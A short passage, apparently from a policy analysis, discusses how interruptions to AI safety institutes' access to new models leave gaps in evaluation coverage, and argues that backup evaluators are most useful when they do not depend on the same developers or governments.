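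Developers may still learn from CAISI's private reports, but the public, foreign governments and rival evaluators can't. During AISI's suspension, the institute could continue less dangerous tests, and on 28 September it reported on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. Losing early access to a new model is harder to work around.

More institutes would provide some backup. If each were out of action for five weeks a year at unrelated times, relying on one institute would leave a gap about 10% of the time, and relying on two would leave a gap about 1% of the time. But their interruptions may be related. AISI and ENISA both depend on American developers, and the US government restricted or delayed foreign access twice between June and October. Anthropic's July halt also applied to external cyber evaluators in every country.

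A backup evaluator is therefore most useful if it does not depend on the same people as the evaluator it would replace. When the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, CAISI could have continued to test them, but it had stopped publishing its findings. Evaluators of open-weight models needed no permission and could publish throughout, but those models were four to seven months behind the frontier on AISI's cyber tests.
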